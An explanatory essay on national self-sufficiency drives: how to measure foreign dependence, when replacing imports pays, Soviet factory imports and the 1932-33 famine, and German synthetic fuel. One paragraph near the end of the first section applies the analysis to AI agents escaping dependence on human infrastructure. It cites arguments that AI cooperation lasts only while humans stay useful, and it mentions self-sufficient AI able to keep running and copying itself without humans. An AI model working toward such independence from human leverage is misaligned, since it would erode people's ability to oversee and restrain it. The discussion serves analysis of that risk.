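# National Self-Sufficiency Drives and the Cost and Speed of Replacing Foreign Suppliers

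## Foreign dependence and how to measure an escape from it

A self-sufficiency drive is a national effort to replace foreign suppliers of some good with domestic ones. Governments have mounted such drives for fuel, rubber, computers, airliners and chips, sometimes because they feared a blockade and sometimes because they wanted the industry itself. The usual method in the twentieth century was import substitution, which means producing goods at home that the country had previously imported, usually with protection from tariffs or quotas. Alexander Hamilton argued for something like it as the first US Treasury secretary, and most of Latin America practised it from the 1930s to the late 1980s. Autarky is an economy's near-complete independence from foreign trade, or the policy of seeking it. A country can substitute imports for decades without approaching autarky, because the new factories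 need foreign machinery, petroleum and chemicals.

*The Economic Logic of Policies to Address Import Dependence in Clean Energy* (Jakob, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2025) defines a country as dependent on a good when imports cover a high share of domestic consumption and come from one or a few supplier countries. Heavy importing or a trade deficit is not enough by itself. The paper also distinguishes flows, such as natural gas, from stocks, such as solar panels. A halt in gas shipments cuts the buyer's energy supply at once, while a halt in panel shipments affects only the building of new capacity, because installed panels keep generating.

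Money is a poor guide to how badly a country needs an import. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reason in one line of algebra. Let $\theta$ be the share of a product's cost that goes on one input, $C$ the product's unit cost and $p$ the input's price. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

so a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by only $\theta$ percent. Suppose gallium, a metal that some chips need, makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure). Its price could rise tenfold and the chip would cost less than 1% more. With no gallium at all there would be no chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States. The danger there is losing the input, and the import bill gives almost no hint of it.

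Relying on foreign suppliers is much safer for a buyer who can switch between them. American textile makers rely heavily on imported inputs, many of them Chinese, but *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) points out that so many countries export textiles that a buyer can often find another supplier quickly. Switching is harder for buyers of truck transmissions.

### The product and what stands behind it

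If a country that has always imported its tyres builds a tyre factory, it may well still need to import the presses that mould the tyres, spare parts for the presses, and rubber, and to hire foreign engineers who know why a batch comes out brittle. The presses are capital goods, which are machines and equipment for making other goods. If so, the country has replaced its dependence on imported tyres with upstream dependence, which is reliance on foreign machines, parts, materials or know-how to make a product at home.

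Supply chains often have fewer suppliers upstream. Akimitsu measured this for AI with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a lone supplier scores 10,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, while the packaging step that joins logic and memory into an AI processor scores 8,100. EUV lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, score 10,000 because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Concentration also rises between stages for minerals such as graphite, which scores 6,114 at the mine and 8,649 at the processing plant. This is mildly encouraging for a self-sufficiency drive, because many governments could build a refinery, whereas the location of deposits is fixed.

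Ordinary trade statistics miss much of a country's foreign dependence because they record only the country that shipped the part. Baldwin and colleagues call this face-value exposure. Their look-through measure also counts the suppliers' suppliers, and so on up the chain, using tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other. Tracing the chain firm by firm soon becomes hopeless, since General Motors, by one count they cite, had 856 direct suppliers and some 18,000 indirect ones. In 2018 China supplied about 1.2% of US carmakers' manufactured inputs at face value and 5.1% on the look-through measure. Because the tables cover whole industries, they cannot show whether that 5.1% consists of parts that many firms could make, such as floor mats, or of a component with a single maker.

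Skills are even harder to count. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that manuals and drawings do not fully record. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs (the factories that make chips on silicon wafers), because thousands of workers each know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This is an untested intuition, but it separates equipment from practice, which a drive's budget tends to lump together. Even if a country can find someone to sell it the equipment, its workers still need time to practice.

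### Six measures

Six measures capture most of what matters about a drive.

- Capital spent is everything that goes into plants, machines, research and training, whether a ministry or a company pays. Announced subsidies are only part of it.
- Years to first output run from the decision to the first units that ordinary customers use. A prototype does not count.
- Years to majority supply run from the same decision to the point where domestic producers cover more than half of the country's use.
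- The price premium is what buyers pay for the home-made good above the price of an equivalent import. If the home-made good is also worse, the true premium is higher than the price tags suggest.
- Frontier lag is how many years a domestic product is behind the best foreign one. It can grow even while the domestic product improves, because foreign firms keep improving theirs.
- Remaining upstream dependence covers the foreign machines, parts, materials and know-how that production still needs once the drive has done its work.

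Improving on one measure can mean doing worse on another. A government that buys a complete factory abroad can start production soon, but it remains almost as dependent on foreign suppliers upstream as before. One that insists on domestic machines from the start will wait longer and probably pay a larger premium.

For armed forces, *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) proposes a related set of measures, including the time to replace stocks after they run out, the number of qualified substitute suppliers, spare-parts capacity and reliance on concentrated foreign inputs. The set suits a country preparing for a crisis. It omits price premium and frontier lag, which largely determine what a home industry costs its owners in years without a crisis.

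### How 60% shrinks to 12%

Governments like to announce the self-sufficiency rate, the share of a country's use of a good that domestic producers supply. Take an imaginary country that uses 100 units of some product a year. Domestic factories make 60 of them, so the headline rate is 60%. Only 40% of that home output, 24 units, comes off domestic machines. Half of those machines (weighted by output) have only domestic parts, which leaves 12 units:

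$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.12$$

So 12% of supply is domestic down to the level of parts. Including raw materials and skills could only lower that share or leave it unchanged.

Which number matters depends on what foreigners stop selling. If they stop selling only the finished product, the country keeps its 60 units. If they stop selling everything, it still has close to 60 at first, because the foreign machines are already installed. Output then falls toward 12 as machines break and spare parts run out. The decline might take decades for a simple press and weeks for a machine that needs constant visits from its maker's technicians.

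Even 12% may be too high, because it is calculated as if each machine made units by itself, while real production lines combine many kinds of machine. Suppose a factory needs ten equally expensive kinds and can buy nine of them at home. Its localization rate, the share of equipment or parts bought by a country's factories that comes from domestic makers, is 90%, but it cannot open a new line without the tenth machine. Localization rates also usually describe one year's purchases. If factories have bought foreign machines for fifteen years and buy 40% of their new machines from domestic makers this year, nearly all their output still comes from the foreign ones.

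Jakob and colleagues distinguish between where a plant is located and who owns it, and "domestic" production can refer to either. Suppose a country uses 100 units and makes 60 of them, but foreign companies own the plants that make 20 of those 60. Its self-sufficiency rate is 60% by location and 40% by ownership. Which figure is better depends on whether the government could keep the foreign-owned plants running without their owners.

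### When a drive pays

The costs of a drive are certain, and the security it buys is worth something only if a cutoff comes. On security grounds alone, it pays when

$$K + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{(1+r)^t} \;<\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t L_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $K$ is the capital cost, $m_t$ the extra amount that buyers pay for domestic goods in year $t$, $p_t$ the chance of a cutoff in that year, and $L_t$ the loss that domestic production would avert in a cutoff. The discount rate $r$ makes later sums count less than present ones.

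Suppose a country imports 2 billion dollars' worth of a good each year. Domestic factories would cost 3 billion to build, and their output would cost 20% more than the imports, adding 0.4 billion a year. Over twenty years at a 5% discount rate, that premium has a present value of 5.0 billion, so replacing the imports would cost 8.0 billion in total. A supply cutoff would cost the economy 20 billion. If the chance of a cutoff is 3% a year, the discounted expected loss is 7.5 billion, slightly less than the cost of replacing the imports. At 4%, the expected loss is 10.0 billion, and replacement is worth the cost. The break-even chance is about 3.2% a year.

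That assumes the factories work from the first year. If they take five years to start, they avert no losses and incur no premium during that time, and the break-even chance rises to 3.8%. Suppose also that the same hostile supplier makes the factories' machines and would withhold them too, so that home production averts only half of the loss. The break-even chance then doubles to 7.7%. Slow starts and remaining upstream dependence can make a drive not worth undertaking even if it looked sound on its capital cost and premium.

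Economists have worked out a more careful version. In 1979 Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, considered a small country that can import freely now but may face an embargo later; their example was Israel deciding whether to build its next warplane itself. Each unit made at home today costs $\phi_0$ against an import price of $P_0$, so the country loses the difference. In return its workers learn, and learning lowers the future home cost, $\phi_1$. The government should expand home output $q$ until

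$$(\phi_0 - P_0)\,u_0 = \xi \, Q \left(-\frac{d\phi_1}{dq}\right) u_1$$

where $\xi$ is the probability of embargo, $Q$ is how much of the good the country would use under one, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the value of an extra dollar of income today and under embargo. The left side is a sure loss. The right side is the gain from cheaper production, weighted by the chance that the country will ever need it.

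In this model, a greater perceived risk of embargo always calls for more home production. The import price expected in a peaceful future makes no difference, because the model assumes that the home industry never becomes competitive, so what it learns is worthless if trade stays open. This assumption rules out the argument that protection can help an industry become competitive. Private firms would not invest without aid, because they would be certain to lose money now and would at best make zero profit later. The model also allows a country to make some of the good to keep its skills alive and import the rest.

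The probability is the weak point in both versions. For most of the paper, Arad and Hillman treat it as the government's subjective estimate. In the example above, the conclusion reverses when the probability rises from 3% to 4% a year, and probably no one could measure a difference that small.

### Cheaper precautions

The loss in the break-even condition should be the damage that remains after cheaper precautions, which can change whether the factories are worth building. Suppose the imaginary country buys a year's supply of the good for 2 billion dollars and pays 0.1 billion a year to store it. The stockpile costs about 3.2 billion over twenty years. If it averts 60% of the damage from a cutoff, it is worth its cost at a 3% annual risk, whereas the factories were not. With the stockpile in place, the factories can avert only the remaining 8 billion of damage, so the annual risk needed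 to justify them rises from 3.2% to 8.0%, even if they start at once.

Jakob and colleagues think stockpiles could work for critical raw materials but would work poorly for solar panels or batteries, which go out of date in storage. Governments also tend to let stockpiles run down. The US National Defense Stockpile held just $912 million of material in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stockpile Gap*. The Congressional Research Service found that this would cover 6% of total net shortfalls in a scenario with one year of fighting and three years of industrial replenishment. In February 2026, the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a public-private stockpile of critical minerals for American companies.

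Adding a second foreign supplier is sometimes better than building a domestic plant. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models whether governments should subsidize backup suppliers in several countries or steer firms to safer domestic ones. Under one standard assumption about demand, subsidizing diversification is the best policy within the model's constraints. Floods and pandemics disrupt domestic suppliers too, and Baldwin and colleagues warn against concentrating supply in one place, even at home. But two suppliers that share a shipping route may fail together, and new suppliers take time to approve. ChinaTalk's *China-Proofing the American Industrial Base* recounts that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut supplies of neon gas in 2022, chipmakers learned that approving new sources of a key input can take over a year.

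The country can also use less of the good by recycling it or designing around it. Sodium batteries, for instance, would greatly reduce the need for lithium. Few governments will pick a single remedy. McGuire's *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Optimal Defense Against Interruptions in Supply* sets out a method for choosing the mix of domestic production, reserves and stand-by capacity. The best mix depends on both the size of the risk and how much risk a country will tolerate.

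Finally, a buyer can make itself useful to its supplier. Jakob and colleagues note that a country is less likely to cut off a partner when that would endanger other trade it values.

That restraint is the reason for asking the same questions about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They run on power plants, chip factories and repair crews that humans operate. If AI agents could replace this infrastructure cheaply and quickly, needing it would give them little lasting reason to cooperate with humans. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of exchange. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that people can restrain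 even a purely acquisitive AI by threatening to withhold production. The threat works only while the AI wants something that it cannot more easily make for itself. Even then, dependence may not be enough. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), cooperation lasts only if humans preferentially restore well-behaved systems after failures, and greater AI autonomy weakens this influence. How long human leverage lasts therefore depends partly on how hard human suppliers are to replace. The end point of that replacement is what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, systems that could keep running and copying themselves if no humans were left.

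## How the Soviet Union imported factories to end its imports, 1928 to 1937

In 1928 the Soviet Union was a country of peasants that relied on foreign firms for much of its advanced machinery. Joseph Stalin's first five-year plan, covering 1928 to 1932, aimed to build heavy industry, and the government started by importing more. Its purchases of foreign machines more than doubled between 1929 and 1931, then fell by almost three-quarters in two years. Soviet officials came to describe the rise and fall as a single strategy of importing machines in order to stop importing them. The government certainly planned the purchases, but it is much less clear that it planned the cuts.

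### Buying a factory

The government paid for machines with exports, mainly grain, timber, oil and furs. Because it held a monopoly on foreign trade, it could spend nearly all the proceeds on industry. In *Russia's Economic Growth* (1934), Arkady Rozengolts, the commissar (minister) for foreign trade, put total imports since the revolution at 8.4 billion gold rubles, of which 7 billion went on machines, metals and other producers' goods. The gold ruble, a unit of account, was worth about 51 US cents at the time of the first plan.

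In the 1920s foreign companies ran mines and factories on Soviet soil under concessions. From 1929 the government mostly bought their knowledge instead. A company that sold technical assistance could not claim a share of the plant, as *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) points out. *Западные источники индустриализации СССР* ("Western sources of the industrialization of the USSR"; Shpotov, 2010) describes the usual terms. The company designed the plant or the production process and listed the machines needed. It handed over patents and trade secrets, sent engineers to supervise construction and start-up, and trained an agreed number of Soviet engineers and workers in its own factories. The Soviet side paid a fee, usually a fixed sum, and provided labour and materials. It could then buy the listed machines wherever they were cheapest or came with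 credit.

Shpotov counts 170 such agreements in heavy industry between 1923 and 1933, based on Soviet records. German companies signed 73 of them, American companies 59, French 11, Swedish 9 and firms from other countries 18. The Soviet side or its partners ended 37 of the 170 early, some because they cost too much and some because Soviet plants could not yet use what the foreigners were offering. The economist Antony Sutton counted 218 agreements between 1929 and 1945, of which 139 were American. Neither count is a good measure of each country's importance, since one agreement might cover a whole steelworks and another a drilling job. The largest plants usually had American designs, but nearly half of their installed equipment came from Germany, where it was often built to American specifications.

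The Great Depression made this easier because Western engineering firms were desperate for orders. By 1932, according to Rozengolts, the Soviet Union was taking 45 to 50% of the machinery exports of nine of the largest countries. It bought 70% of the lathes and other machine tools that Germany exported that year.

Soviet officials thought people learned far more from training abroad than from visiting experts, and they sent hundreds of engineers and workers a year. One engineer was surprised that American firms let the visitors sketch and copy nearly anything that was not a patented secret.

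Copying without a licence was also routine. In August 1929 Henry Ford's deputy Charles Sorensen discovered that the Red Putilov works in Leningrad was building Ford's Fordson tractor from drawings of dismantled American machines. The copies were hard to assemble and often broke down, because the factory knew neither Ford's production methods nor how to make the special steels. Engineers could not learn either by measuring the tractor's parts. In 1931 the head of the organization building the Gorky car plant ordered copies of whatever foreign machine tools Soviet factories were able to make.

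### The Stalingrad tractor works

In July 1927 the government approved a plant at Stalingrad (now Volgograd) to build 10,000 American-type tractors a year. By the end of 1928 it had raised the target to 40,000. In November 1929, before the walls were finished, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, raised it again to 50,000. The Politburo had already brought the opening forward by a year.

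A Soviet institute had designed the original plant without foreign help. Once the target had quadrupled, the government turned to the United States, where no single firm would take on the whole design. Albert Kahn's company, which had designed Ford's car factories, designed the three main shops. Other firms designed the forge, the foundry, the presses, the heat-treatment shops and the power station. The Soviet organization in charge had never built anything like this, so an American engineer named Calder ran the construction site instead of just advising on it. The main buildings went up in eleven months. The builders finished the foundry in 191 days, though American engineers had proposed 375.

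The walls went up early, but on 1 May 1930, seven weeks before the opening, the works had only about a quarter of its equipment. Managers wanted 25 tractors to show the party congress, so workers made the parts by hand, with files, and gave up after making four tractors. The plant still opened on 17 June. Stalin (1930), in *Tractor Works, Stalingrad*, hailed the 50,000 tractors it was to build each year as "projectiles shattering the old bourgeois world".

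Nearly two years of trouble followed. The plant needed metal in 260 shapes and sizes. The local steelworks accepted orders for 103 of them, and its steel was so poor that the director feared it would break the presses' dies. By December 1930 the main shops had over 90% of their machines, but the tool and repair shops were still short of machines and were making tractor parts instead of maintaining the production line. An American who had worked at Ford for years estimated that the assembly line moved for about a third of working time.

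The Stalingrad factory also struggled to keep workers. Of 7,000 the authorities sent in one draft, only 1,909 were working there in April 1931. Housing was so short that some men slept in the workshops, and in November 1930 sewage in the water supply started a typhoid epidemic. Yudina (2021), in *Sociocultural Perception and Living Conditions of Foreign Citizens in Stalingrad*, attributes the recruitment of foreigners in the city to this shortage of local labour.

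According to the encyclopedia article *Volgograd Tractor Plant*, the plant reached its full rate of 144 tractors a day, or roughly 50,000 a year, by April 1932, with equipment from more than eighty American companies and several German ones. The government took just under three years to get from the decision to the opening, and almost two more to reach full output.

Rozengolts put the imports for the Stalingrad tractor plant at 35 million gold rubles, or about 18 million dollars. The government spent 80 million on foreign tractors and spare parts in 1931 alone. Imported equipment for the tractor plants at Stalingrad, Kharkov and Chelyabinsk cost 75 to 80 million together, a bargain in foreign currency compared with the more than 225 million spent on all the tractors the country had ever imported. These figures omit everything Soviet citizens paid for, including the buildings, a settlement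 for 74,000 people and the scrap from the first two years. They also omit whatever the designs and advice cost. Shpotov (2013), in *Шаг назад и два вперед* ("A step back and two forward"), notes that the trade statistics left out purchases of know-how.

Other Soviet plants had troubles like Stalingrad's. In 1929 Ford agreed to help build a plant at Nizhny Novgorod, later renamed Gorky, to make 100,000 cars a year. In return, the Soviet side was to buy $30 million worth of Ford products over four years, according to Time's *Ford & Soviet*. *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (1990) reports that materials arrived late and workers kept leaving to find food and better housing. Ford lost money on the venture, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company's Foundry at Molotov Avtozavod, Gorky, USSR, 1935*. Shpotov finds that machines across Soviet industry in the 1930s could stand idle for up to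 60% of working time.

### Why imports collapsed

In 1934 Rozengolts declared the effort complete, writing that Soviet plants now made practically all the machinery the country needed and that "there is not a machine we cannot manufacture." Spending on imported equipment had fallen from over 600 million rubles in 1931 to 270 million in 1932 and roughly 60 million in 1933.

His own customs table is less dramatic:

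| Imports, millions of rubles | 1929 | 1931 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and accessories | 207 | 490 | 131 |
| Tractors and spare parts | 35 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Pig iron | 34 | 125 | 47 |
| Non-ferrous metals | 59 | 49 | 22 |
| Cotton | 117 | 40 | 10 |
| Wool | 84 | 32 | 21 |

Machinery imports fell by 73% between 1931 and 1933 according to the table, but by about 90% according to Rozengolts's text. He did not explain the difference, which may come from different definitions of equipment.

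The economist Michael Dohan (1976) argued in *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934* that the country's autarky was unplanned. Planners had expected to go on trading, and many had forecast that total imports would rise. Then the Depression cut Soviet export prices much more than import prices, so the country had to export more to buy the same goods. At the same time, foreign governments restricted Soviet goods, complaining of dumping and forced labour.

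The debts for machines already ordered did not shrink when export prices fell. By Soviet figures, they stood at 1.4 billion rubles at the end of 1931, of which about a billion was real debt and the rest mostly commitments such as undelivered orders. About 625 million rubles fell due in 1933, nearly five times what the country spent on foreign machines that year, and more than half of it was owed to Germany. New credit was very expensive, since American buyers of Soviet promissory notes were discounting them at rates of up to 27%.

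Stalin's orders support Dohan's account. Shpotov reports that on 25 August 1931 Stalin told colleagues to stop signing contracts in the United States and to break existing ones where possible. He cited currency difficulties and unacceptable credit terms, and allowed no exception even for the most important projects. The Stalingrad plant was then eight months short of full output. In February 1933 the government banned imports of many types of machine that it had planned to import that year, so Soviet factories were probably not yet making them. Dohan adds that until about 1935 most Soviet analysts denied that the new factories were meant to reduce total imports. The view that the Soviet Union had deliberately pursued self-sufficiency became standard only later. Oscar Sanchez-Sibony also blames the world economy in *Depression Stalinism* (2014), and notes that Karl Polanyi had said much the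 same in 1944.

As a rough test, if new factories had made imports unnecessary, the table should show imports falling fastest for the goods those factories made. Tractors fit this pattern well. Wool does not, because spending on imported wool fell even though the new factories did not produce it and peasants had slaughtered much of the country's livestock rather than surrender it to collective farms. Lower world prices explain part of that fall, but probably not all of it. The country probably also bought less wool to save money, despite the shortage.

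Dohan's case is weaker for the later 1930s. By February 1934 the discount on Soviet notes in America had dropped to 10%, and Germany and Czechoslovakia soon offered long, cheap loans, yet trade stayed low. By then the country could manage with fewer imports. *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s* (Davies and Harrison, 2000) finds that output per head rose little under the first plan, when imports were high. Nearly all the interwar growth in average incomes came under the second plan, from 1933 to 1937, especially in 1934 to 1936. Good harvests helped, as did the machines bought before 1932, which kept working after the buying stopped. Most plausibly, the government deliberately bought the means of producing at home, and debt then forced it to rely on them years earlier than it had intended. Rozengolts denied that his country stood for autarky and offered to buy more if lenders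 improved their terms.

### Grain and famine

The grain for export had to come from peasants, who had little reason to sell it at the prices the state offered. From late 1929 the government forced them into collective farms, where officials could seize the harvest more easily. It also deported about 2.3 million people in the 1930s as kulaks, or supposedly rich peasants. Farm output collapsed. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) reports estimates of 5 to 10.8 million deaths in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Most victims died in Ukraine, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

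Grain exports jumped in 1930 to pay for industrial equipment and continued through the famine, as a chart in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Soviet Grain Exports* shows. *Famine, 1931-1933*, on the history website The Dmitriev Affair, reports that the state exported 1.8 million tons while people starved, to service debts to Germany and buy machinery, and held more than 3 million tons in reserve in 1933. At half a kilogram per person a day, or about 1,700 calories, the exported grain alone could have fed almost ten million people for a year.

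Holodomor Museum's *Export of grain* argues that stopping exports could have prevented the famine without harming industrialization, since wheat had become so cheap that timber and oil earned much more. The claim about industrialization is a little too strong, because 625 million rubles of debt were falling due and officials wanted every source of foreign currency they had. But the museum's point about prices makes the exports harder to defend, because each ton taken from hungry villages bought so little. The grain would also have saved people only if the government had been willing to hand it over. The government was already keeping larger reserves, and in early 1933 its police stopped some 220,000 Ukrainian peasants who were trying to leave their villages.

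Those who survived also had less to consume during the drive, according to pioneering work by the economists Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman around 1960. They found that consumption per head did not regain its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Robert Allen later recalculated the figures and reached a more favorable result, but R. W. Davies and colleagues objected that he had overestimated how much farm produce was left for people to eat.

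### Did Stalin's policy speed up growth?

Soviet output certainly grew. Davies and Harrison estimate that real income per head rose by roughly 60% between 1928 and 1940. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, a 2012 set of slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, puts the rise at 80%, with twenty times as many machine tools. Economists dispute how much Russia would have grown under a leader other than Stalin.

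Much of the potential lay in moving people. By one estimate 87% of Soviet workers were in farming in 1928 and produced 48% of output, so the average worker elsewhere produced about seven times as much. If a tenth of the workforce moved and productivity in each sector stayed the same, output would change by

$$10 \times \frac{0.52}{0.13} - 10 \times \frac{0.48}{0.87} \approx 34 \text{ percent}$$

Zhuravskaya and colleagues use this calculation to illustrate how much there was to gain. The result is very sensitive to the share of the workforce in farming. With the 74% share given in the 2012 slides, the gain drops to about 14%.

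Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) credited Soviet policy with realizing this potential. Planners invested heavily in industry and gave factory jobs to peasants who had been adding little to farm output. Allen doubted that a capitalist Russia would have grown as fast.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, disagree. They built a model with two sectors, farming and everything else, and measured the "wedges", the gaps between how the economy used labour and capital and how a frictionless market would have used them. They then projected the tsarist economy's wedges and productivity trends past 1928. Against that baseline, Stalin's policies left Soviet citizens worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption from 1928 to 1940 and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 would have been 1% worse off over a lifetime,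 not counting repression. In a later version, the team concluded that Stalin did move labour and capital into industry, but that productivity within both sectors fell so far below trend that total output was no higher than on the tsarist path.

This argument depends mostly on the baseline. If Soviet Russia had followed interwar Japan, it would have grown much faster than it did under Stalin. If it had kept the New Economic Policy of 1921 to 1928, which allowed private farming and trade, the result depends on how quickly productivity would have improved. At Japan's 2% a year, Stalin's record compares very badly. At the tsarist 0.5%, his economy starts behind and catches up by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have been better off under the older policy. A 2021 study by Korolev used the growth of other countries to forecast how Russia would have developed without the revolution.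 It mostly finds that Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, but the result changes with the specification. Zhuravskaya and colleagues side with Cheremukhin's team, but Sergei Guriev belongs to both groups.

Both camps' simulations, by Allen and by Cheremukhin's team, suggest that the New Economic Policy without collectivization would probably have done better than the actual policy. So even the more favourable account of Soviet industrialization does not imply that the famine was necessary for it.

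None of these models separates out the effect of the imported factories. A government that did not coerce the peasants could also have bought factories from these eager sellers, but probably fewer, because the peasants would have eaten or held back more of their grain, leaving less to export.

### What the country still had to buy

In 1933 the Soviet Union still imported 131 million rubles' worth of machines, as well as metals for the new plants. It spent more on foreign pig iron that year than in 1929. In 1937 a Soviet trade journal was still calling for an end to imports of non-ferrous metals.

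Soviet industry's larger dependence was on new foreign designs. Most of the foreign engineers had left by 1932, and the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the growth of most Soviet industries up to 1941 to installing and expanding the Western plants from those few years. Shpotov finds that Soviet industry then went a long time without renewing its equipment. It later renewed this equipment with American deliveries under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme, and with machinery seized from Germany. By one estimate, the Soviet Union took at least two-thirds of the German aircraft and electrical industries and most of the rocket factories.

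In the late 1950s the government began buying foreign technology again, in fields where it had taken little from Germany, such as chemicals, shipbuilding and computers. Between 1959 and 1963 it bought at least fifty complete chemical plants to make products that no Soviet factory had made before. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes much of this continued reliance on foreign technology to how the state rewarded its managers. They earned bonuses for producing more in the current year, and stopping a line to install a new process put those bonuses at risk. Staff at the Stalingrad tractor plant, which had been modern when the country bought it, therefore had little reason to design its successor.

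## Synthetic fuel in Germany and synthetic rubber in the United States

The Soviet Union bought factories to make goods that foreign factories already made, whereas Germany and the United States needed to replace raw materials. Germany had little oil and the United States had no rubber plantations, so both governments turned to chemists to make substitutes from materials their countries had in abundance. In 1943 German plants made almost 4 million tons of fuel from coal, but the country was still short of fuel. In 1945 American plants made about 756,000 tons of synthetic rubber, more than the country had used in a normal peacetime year.

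### Petrol from coal

Coal and petrol both consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, but coal has less hydrogen and much bigger molecules. To hydrogenate coal, a plant grinds it, mixes it with oil into a paste and pumps the paste into a thick steel vessel with hydrogen gas. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) gives a temperature of 400 to 600°C and a pressure of 200 to 700 times atmospheric. The heat breaks the big molecules, and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, helps hydrogen attach to the pieces. This produces an oil, and a second stage passes the oil's vapour over another catalyst to make petrol.

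The Fischer-Tropsch process, which two German chemists discovered in 1923, takes the coal apart completely. Steam and hot coal react to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The plant cleans this gas, because sulphur ruins the catalyst, and passes it over cobalt at about 200°C. There the carbon atoms join into chains:

$$n\,\mathrm{CO} + (2n+1)\,\mathrm{H_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{C}_n\mathrm{H}_{2n+2} + n\,\mathrm{H_2O}$$

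Short chains make petrol, longer ones diesel, and the longest wax. The process needs much lower pressures than hydrogenation and makes excellent diesel, but its petrol is poor. Its octane number, which measures how well a fuel resists igniting too early in the engine, is 40 to 45, according to the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (1946), a record of interviews with Heinrich Bütefisch, a director of the chemical combine I.G. Farben. Petrol from hydrogenated black coal had an octane number of 74 to 78. Aircraft need high-octane fuel, so the air force wanted hydrogenation.

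The know-how behind synthetic fuel was much older than the Nazi self-sufficiency drive. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) traces it to synthetic ammonia, which the chemical company BASF first made on an industrial scale in 1913. To find a catalyst, a BASF team had tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments. BASF's engineers also kept hot, compressed hydrogen from making their steel vessels brittle by lining each vessel with a low-carbon tube and drilling holes in the outer shell to let the gas escape.

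Friedrich Bergius began applying high pressure to coal in 1912 or 1913. His process worked but yielded only a little low-quality petrol. BASF, by then part of I.G. Farben, took it up at Leuna in 1925. In *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, Stranges gives most of the credit for its success to catalysts that could tolerate sulphur and to splitting the reaction into two stages. Leuna started commercial production in 1927, about fourteen years after Bergius's first experiments. When Hitler demanded independence in fuel, German engineers had been running a full-sized plant for nine years.

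### A guaranteed price and an 18-month deadline

Leuna's petrol could not compete with imports. In November 1932, I.G. Farben was holding production to 100,000 tons a year for financial reasons, according to Nuremberg testimony in the Mazal Library. Tariffs were already helping by then; *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* records that the government raised the duty on imported oil from 77 to 129 Reichsmarks a ton in April 1930.

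The Nazi government went further. On 14 December 1933 the economics ministry guaranteed I.G. Farben a price and a volume of sales, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which later tried the company's directors. In return, the ministry wanted 350,000 tons of fuel a year from the Leuna plant. The ten-year contract obliged the company to hand back large excess profits, a term it had not expected the government to enforce. In 1934 the ministry forced the brown-coal companies to join and pay for a second producer, Brabag.

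Hitler (1936), in a memorandum published as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky*, ordered that fuel production be "brought to final completion within 18 months". He called the cost "quite irrelevant" and told industry to stop making excuses about unfinished rubber processes. He also dismissed stockpiling, arguing that no state could store enough for a war of more than about a year. But he saw synthetic materials as a stopgap until Germany could conquer land with food and raw materials. Nazi leaders believed that shortages of raw materials had been a main cause of Germany's defeat in 1918. *The Oil Industry in Nazi Germany, 1936–1945* (Stokes, 1985) cites later research that gives more weight to failing transport and shortages of coal and labour.

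The memorandum became the basis of the Four Year Plan, which Hermann Göring ran from October 1936. For fuel, the plan called for ten new hydrogenation plants costing 1,150 million marks. Göring forecast that fuel output, including domestic crude oil, would rise from 1.4 million tons in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940. I.G. Farben had earlier estimated that producing an extra 2 million tons a year would cost about 600 million marks.

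The builders soon ran short of steel, workers and private capital. In July 1938 the government cut the fuel targets by 15%. Krammer reports that output in 1940 was about 5% below the reduced goal, which is roughly a fifth below Göring's forecast. Hitler's deadline had passed in February 1938. Germany imported about 5 million tons of oil that year, some 70% of its supply.

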